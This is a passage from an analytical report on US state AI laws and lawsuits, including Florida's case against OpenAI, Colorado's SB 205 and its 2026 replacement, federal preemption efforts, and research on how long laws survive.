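Whether ChatGPT's answers are speech matters more for the rest of Florida's complaint than for the deception claim. The deception claim can succeed either way, because the alleged lie is in what OpenAI told parents. The negligence and defective design claims depend partly on what ChatGPT wrote to its users. If those answers are protected speech, a court would have to consider whether the state may impose liability for them at all, even if the attorney general had no political motive.

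Uthmeier's proposed remedy raises similar problems. Stan reports that he wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. An order to stop calling the product safe would correct the alleged lie, but keeping every minor off ChatGPT would also cut teenagers off from help with algebra and much other lawful information. A judge could accept Florida's deception claim and still find the ban on minors too broad.

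Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute expects the suit to be useful to others "win or lose". His *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (2026) describes it as a likely model for plaintiffs and a signal to legislators about which chatbot problems need new laws.

### The defenses AI companies are using

OpenAI's reported court defenses concern what ChatGPT is and who is responsible for crimes, and have little to do with officials' ambitions. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow told the court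 the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct.

The company could not use a motive defense in those cases, because the plaintiffs are private citizens and only the government can violate the First Amendment. But it could also use the arguments about speech and products in the states' suits, where they are safer than accusing an attorney general of a vendetta. That accusation would require evidence the company may not have, and it could annoy an official with whom the company hopes to settle.

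A First Amendment challenge to the content of a child safety law does not require proof of a political motive, such as wanting votes or disliking the companies affected. A law that restricts too much speech is invalid even if every legislator who voted for it sincerely wanted to protect children. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has been fighting California's 2022 design code for online services that children use. The legislature passed the code unanimously, but in March 2025 a federal judge blocked it for a second time, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. California appealed.

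## Which laws and cases have lasted

A unanimous vote did not protect California's design code in court. Broad support might do more to protect a law from later legislators, who need votes to change it. Political scientists have tested this idea mostly on Congress, and their results favor broad coalitions less than one might expect.

### Research on how long laws survive

Congress leaves some major laws unchanged for decades and rewrites others soon after passing them. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones. A unified majority can write the law it wants and protect it against future change. A later project by the same researchers, summarized on the grant database Grantome, found that Congress was quicker to amend laws passed under divided government.

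Bipartisan laws may still last longer despite this finding, because Maltzman and Shipan judged how "diverse" a coalition was mainly by whether the parties shared control of the government and how far the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. By those measures, a chatbot law that a Democratic trifecta passes almost unanimously comes from a unified coalition. All 14 states that enacted chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 had trifectas, so if anything, the finding suggests that those laws are more likely to last.

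An amended law hasn't necessarily failed. Maltzman and Shipan count changes that strengthen a law as well as changes that weaken it. If a state passed a mild chatbot law and toughened it a year later, the law would count in data like theirs as one that hadn't lasted.

Research on outright termination puts more weight on elections. Lewis (2002) found that 62 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) likewise found that changes in the parties' strength in Congress had a large effect on whether federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 survived.

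Repeals of whole laws are rarer. *Undoing Past Policies* describes research by Ragusa and Nate Birkhead that sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types. Repeals were the least likely type to pass either chamber. One party's control of the whole federal government only weakly predicted whether a repeal would succeed. It mattered far more whether the majority party was united and whether it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority.

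Ragusa and Birkhead used survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live, to study when Congress repeals laws. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeal became more likely as voters removed the coalition that had passed a law. The risk of repeal is greatest in a law's first ten years. After that, people and companies have organized their affairs around the law, and the groups that benefit from it will fight to keep it.

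Nearly every state AI law is still well within those ten years. But party control rarely changes in many states, so a party-line law in California could easily outlast a bipartisan one in a state where control changes often. All of this research also concerns Congress, where a minority can block a repeal much more easily than in most state legislatures.

### Colorado's law is replaced before it starts

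Colorado's 2024 law, SB 205, was the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. It required companies that built or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful bias. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers when it passed and when they replaced it two years later. Based on research about Congress, the law should have been fairly safe under those conditions.

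The 2024 vote on SB 205 was partisan, though less so than the vote on Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination by insurers. All nine sponsors were Democrats. In the House, Democrats voted 39 to 6 for the bill and Republicans voted 16 to 2 against it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). That gives a party-difference index of 0.87 − 0.11 = 0.76. The Senate's final vote was 28 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CO SB205* (2024). Democrats had 23 seats there, so at least five of the 12 Republicans supported the bill.

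KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that soon after Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI law, he, its main sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns. All three are Democrats. Businesses and consumer advocates failed to agree on changes in the 2025 session and again in a special session that August, so legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. Polis then formed a working group of technology companies, other businesses, labor and lawyers, which produced the framework for a replacement, SB 189.

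That bill reached final passage 12 days after it was introduced. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). At least 11 of the 12 Senate Republicans and at least 14 of the 22 House Republicans must have voted for it, though all four lead sponsors were Democrats. Rodriguez said that everybody had both lost and won.

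Suppose a Denver woman applies for an apartment and the landlord's software gives her a low score. Under the 2024 law, the landlord and the software's developer would both have had to take reasonable care that such scores didn't discriminate unlawfully. The new law drops that requirement and relies on the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The landlord must tell the applicant that it uses the software. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. She can correct false information about herself and ask for a person to review the decision.

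Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the new law also omits bias audits. An applicant can challenge her own score, but she can't tell from it whether the software scores Black or disabled applicants lower on average. Without audits, anyone outside the company will find that pattern much harder to detect.

Enforcement is weaker too. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 the office must give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation. People can still sue over discrimination under older laws, and the new law sets out how courts should divide blame between a developer and the company using its product. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat who voted for the bill, called it "nowhere near enough" and wants consumers to be able to sue under it.

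### The case against the 2024 law

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Weiser in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it brought six constitutional claims, most prominently that the law would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24.

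The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, which sharply limits a state's power to treat people differently by race. A lender's software might never look at race but still approve 70 percent of white applicants and 55 percent of Black applicants. SB 205 required companies to watch for such gaps and act on the risk that they were unlawful. In the department's view, a lender that feared liability would take account of race when adjusting its software to close the gap, so the state, in trying to prevent discrimination, would have pushed a private company to discriminate by race.

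There are reasonable answers to the Justice Department's argument. The law covered only unlawful differences, and a lender can often narrow a gap without considering any applicant's race, for instance by dropping an input that predicts repayment badly. But the line between fixing a bad input and working toward a racial target is not always clear, and the argument is more serious than the department's press release makes it sound. There, the Justice Department (2026) accused states of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

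The department also objected to an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which it described as a carveout for discriminatory algorithms. The exemption in SB 205 was narrower than that description, covering the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. Advertising a job to more people is different from preferring some of them once they apply, though a court might still have found the exemption suspect.

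No court has decided the challenge to SB 205. A magistrate judge paused enforcement on April 27 because both sides had asked for a pause, not because of any finding against the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser argued that legislators were likely to replace or amend the law soon.

Weiser gave up more than it first seemed, because the order covers both the law due to start on June 30 and any replacement that legislators passed in the same session. His office can't even investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. As worded, the ban on investigations protects every company, not only xAI.

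*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Weiser's office scheduled a hearing on those rules for October 26. The docket showed no request for an injunction by mid-November. The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, but for several months the state may be unable to punish companies that ignore them. Weiser's successor takes office that month and will inherit the rules, the lawsuit and any pause in enforcement.

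### Why Colorado changed its mind

Party explains less of this history than the federal rhetoric suggests. Democrats wrote the law, delayed it and replaced it, while in power throughout. The sharpest disagreement was among Democrats. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that Polis supported the Republican plan in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, while Weiser was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed it. Party does help explain the final margin, because Republicans had mostly rejected a duty to prevent bias but were willing to vote for notices and appeals.

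Industry opposition fits the timing best. Companies persuaded the governor and the bill's sponsor to promise changes in 2024, long before xAI sued. LexBlog points out that the effort to amend the law also began before Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Business groups then had seats in the working group that designed the replacement. Labor and consumer groups did too, which is one reason the law wasn't simply repealed.

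It is hard to say how much of that opposition was about real costs. Critics warned that SB 205 would burden any company with employees or customers in Colorado, and that technology companies might avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. These warnings are plausible for a law that covered so much of the economy, but a company that just disliked being regulated would have given the same ones. Nobody ever had to comply with the law, so the predictions can't be checked against actual costs.

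The lawsuit came too late to start the rewrite, though it may have influenced its contents. The new law leaves out the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked. That exemption was an exception to the definition of algorithmic discrimination, so it had no use once legislators dropped the duty to prevent such discrimination. Its removal therefore need not have been a response to the suit, even though companies had little reason to oppose an exemption that protected them. EPIC expects that the rewrite may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

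The delays probably did a lot to hurt SB 205's chances of lasting. Ragusa argues that laws survive because the people who benefit from them resist losing them. No tenant or job applicant in Colorado had ever used SB 205, so although advocacy groups supported it, it had no beneficiaries to defend it. Delay also gave companies less reason to prepare. The Grantome summary makes the general point that companies won't invest in complying with a law they expect legislators to revise, and Colorado's leaders had announced plans to revise SB 205 within weeks of passing it.

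Neither side regards the replacement as final. The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing* reports that business groups planned to press their concerns during the rulemaking, while one of the House's leading progressives promised a stronger bill the next year. The combined vote of 91 to 7 may therefore be better evidence of fatigue than of a lasting compromise.

### What the December 2025 order can do

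Trump's Executive Order 14365 sets up a process by which state AI laws "will be discouraged, challenged, and potentially preempted," according to the law firm Proskauer (*Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). The order itself cannot repeal a state law, because only Congress, or a federal agency using power that Congress has given it, can override one.

An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department is responsible for challenging state laws. To discourage such laws, the order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and to deny states that have them part of their remaining federal broadband money. It told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants. It also told White House officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

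The order's exception for child safety applied only to the draft law, which was not supposed to override state protections for children. It did not limit the task force or the threat to broadband money. A Republican legislator who took the exception as a promise to leave chatbot laws alone misread the order. The exception probably still had some value as a political signal, because an administration that has publicly exempted a subject will find it awkward to sue states over that subject.

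The intervention in Colorado appears to have been the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the intervention to the task force and to the administration's March 2026 National AI Legislative Framework. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July, two months after Colorado repealed SB 205, a new administration proposal against state AI laws still named the state as an example.

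In August the Justice Department took xAI's side again, this time against a very different kind of law, Minnesota's ban on AI that makes realistic nude images from ordinary pictures (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Both parties have passed laws against nonconsensual sexual images, and Minnesota's House was evenly split between Democrats and Republicans in 2026, so the ban needed at least one Republican vote there. Despite broad agreement about the harm, the federal government backed a challenge to the remedy, a penalty of $500,000 per violation.

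Minnesota's ban has survived so far, mainly because xAI sued late. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the company sued on July 27, nearly three months after the governor signed the ban and days before it took effect. The judge refused an injunction on September 4, citing that delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day. Minnesota can enforce its law while Colorado can't enforce its own, but no court has ruled on whether either law is constitutional.

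Both of these interventions helped xAI, whose owner spent heavily to elect Trump, and both were against Democratic attorneys general. That looks partisan, although xAI had chosen the laws and the defendants before the department got involved. A fairer test of partisanship would be whether the task force ever challenges a strict chatbot law in a Republican state.

### Resistance in Congress and among attorneys general

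The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote is the most quoted evidence that both parties want to protect state authority, but they agree less than the margin suggests. By then the moratorium's supporters knew they would lose, and even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had led the push for it, voted to remove it. Several of the 99 have since supported some kind of federal override.

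The letters from state attorneys general are better evidence because nobody had to sign them. Forty signed the letter against the ten-year ban in 2025, and 36 signed another that November, when Republicans in Washington were again trying to preempt state laws. Only 11 of the 28 Republican attorneys general signed the November letter, though three months earlier 24 had signed the letter to AI companies about sexual conversations with children. So more than half of the Republicans who criticized the companies were unwilling to oppose the White House on preemption, or at least did not bother to.

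Still, 11 Republicans were enough to give Republican members of Congress a respectable reason to vote against preemption. The 11 had something to lose by annoying the president. Some may simply have wanted to protect the powers of their own office, a motive that would apply under any president.

Congress has not overridden the states so far. As of early December 2026, the Great American AI Act and the GUARD Act on companion chatbots were both still bills. The Great American AI Act would suspend mostly Democratic laws on frontier models for three years and leave most chatbot laws in place. The GUARD Act won unanimous support in committee, and it could displace chatbot laws that both parties passed if its final version overrides stricter state rules. Popular state laws could therefore be replaced sooner, because Congress is more likely to agree on a national version.

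### A coalition that outlasted its members

The states' case against Meta is the best available test of whether a cross-party coalition can survive elections. A bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation in November 2021. In October 2023, 33 states filed a joint complaint in federal court, and others sued separately. They accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked while telling the public that the platforms were safe. Meta settled with the states in August 2026.

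At least ten of the 33 states had a new attorney general by then. In most of them, including Kentucky, Oregon and West Virginia, the successor came from the same party. Pennsylvania and Virginia were harder tests of whether the coalition would last. In Pennsylvania, a Republican took over in January 2025 from an appointee of the Democratic governor, and in Virginia, a Democrat replaced a Republican a year later. Nearly every state had claims in the settlement, so the coalition can't have lost many members to elections.

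The case had other strengths besides its breadth. Meta could afford to pay, and New Mexico's $375 million verdict had shown that a jury would hold it responsible. The evidence came largely from Meta's own documents, so it remained available when an official left office. A new attorney general who dropped the case would have given up a share of any settlement and had to explain why to parents, but could have abandoned a weaker or less lucrative case without anyone noticing.

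Missouri belonged to the Meta coalition, and its attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had also opened an inquiry into chatbots that ranked Trump last on antisemitism. Bailey's successor, a fellow Republican, inherited both in September 2025. The inquiry seems to have lapsed, while the Meta case went on to a settlement. The comparison is rough because, although both matters were in the same office and went through the same change of attorney general, the inquiry was at a much earlier stage and had a far weaker legal basis.

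### Two suits change hands

The November 2026 elections will soon provide better evidence, because incoming Democrats in Kansas and Iowa will inherit Republican suits against OpenAI. The suits are new, so the incoming officials could drop them without losing years of work if they thought their predecessors had sued for publicity.

There are good reasons to expect these cases to continue. Democrats worry about children and AI at least as much as Republicans do, and Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, made many of the same allegations on the same day. Iowa also planned to pay its outside law firm a share of any winnings. If the other states have the same arrangement, a successor can continue the case without spending much of the office's budget.

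If the Democrats in Kansas and Iowa keep the suits, that will therefore be only weak evidence of durability, because keeping them is easy and popular. If either drops a suit that Mayes's office is still pursuing on nearly the same complaint, that will be strong evidence against durability, and the change of party will be the most obvious possible cause. The new officials could also narrow the cases, for example by keeping the claims about false promises to parents and dropping those about AI agents that hack other companies. That wouldn't necessarily be a political retreat, since the hacking claims have the weakest connection to consumer protection.

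We will learn more from Texas about enforcement that was partisan from the start. Nathan Johnson, the Democrat who succeeds Ken Paxton, might well continue an investigation of chatbots and children but end the demand for Media Matters' records, which a court had already found was probably retaliatory. If he does both, the harm and the quality of the case would have mattered more than the party of the person who began it.

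Some cases will end for reasons unrelated to elections. The Republican attorney general who brought Kentucky's suit against Character.AI is still in office, but the company has since gone bankrupt. Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, though it makes collecting a penalty much harder.

### Outcomes compared

The table covers laws and cases whose later history is at least partly known. "Breadth" means the support each had at the start.

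| Law or case | Harm | Breadth | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado insurance law (2021) | Discrimination | Almost entirely Democratic votes | The 2026 rewrite left it alone |
| Colorado SB 205 (2024) | Discrimination | Mostly Democratic votes, with some Republicans in the Senate | Delayed, then replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 189 (2026) | Opaque automated decisions | Large majorities of both parties | Duties begin in January 2027; enforcement paused |
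| California design code (2022) | Danger to children online | Unanimous | Blocked twice by a federal judge; state appealed |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Danger to children from chatbots | Democrats and at least three Republican senators | In force; stricter rules added in 2026 |
| Minnesota image ban (2026) | Sexual images | At least one House Republican needed | In force; xAI appealing |
| States' claims against Meta | Danger to children online | Nearly every state | Settled in August 2026 |
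| Missouri inquiry into chatbot rankings | Political bias | One Republican | Apparently lapsed under a Republican successor |
| October 2026 suits against OpenAI | Danger to children from chatbots | Seven Republicans and one Democrat | Pending; two pass to Democrats |

Laws and cases about child safety have lasted best, and those about political bias and discrimination have lasted worst. Breadth of political support alone is a much weaker predictor. Every legislator voted for the design code, but it is blocked. Colorado's 2021 insurance law had almost no Republican support and is still law, while the state's SB 205 had support from several Republicans and is no longer law.

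A likely reason is the number of opponents each law created. The 2021 law applied to insurers, which a state commissioner already regulated. SB 205 applied to employers, landlords, lenders, hospitals and schools, and to the companies that sold them software. Chatbot laws mostly affect a few dozen companies. Discrimination laws tend to cover many businesses and child safety laws few, so nine examples can't show whether a law lasted because of the harm it addressed or the number of businesses it covered.

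The laws also faced different opponents. Judges blocked the design code, legislators replaced SB 205, and a federal task force helped challenge two of the laws. Support from both parties can deter a legislature from repealing a law, but it does not protect the law from a First Amendment claim.

The largest problem with the comparison is that the chatbot laws are new. California's has been in force for less than a year, and most of the 2026 laws are younger or haven't taken effect, so they have had little time to fail. SB 205 also looked secure when the legislature passed it.
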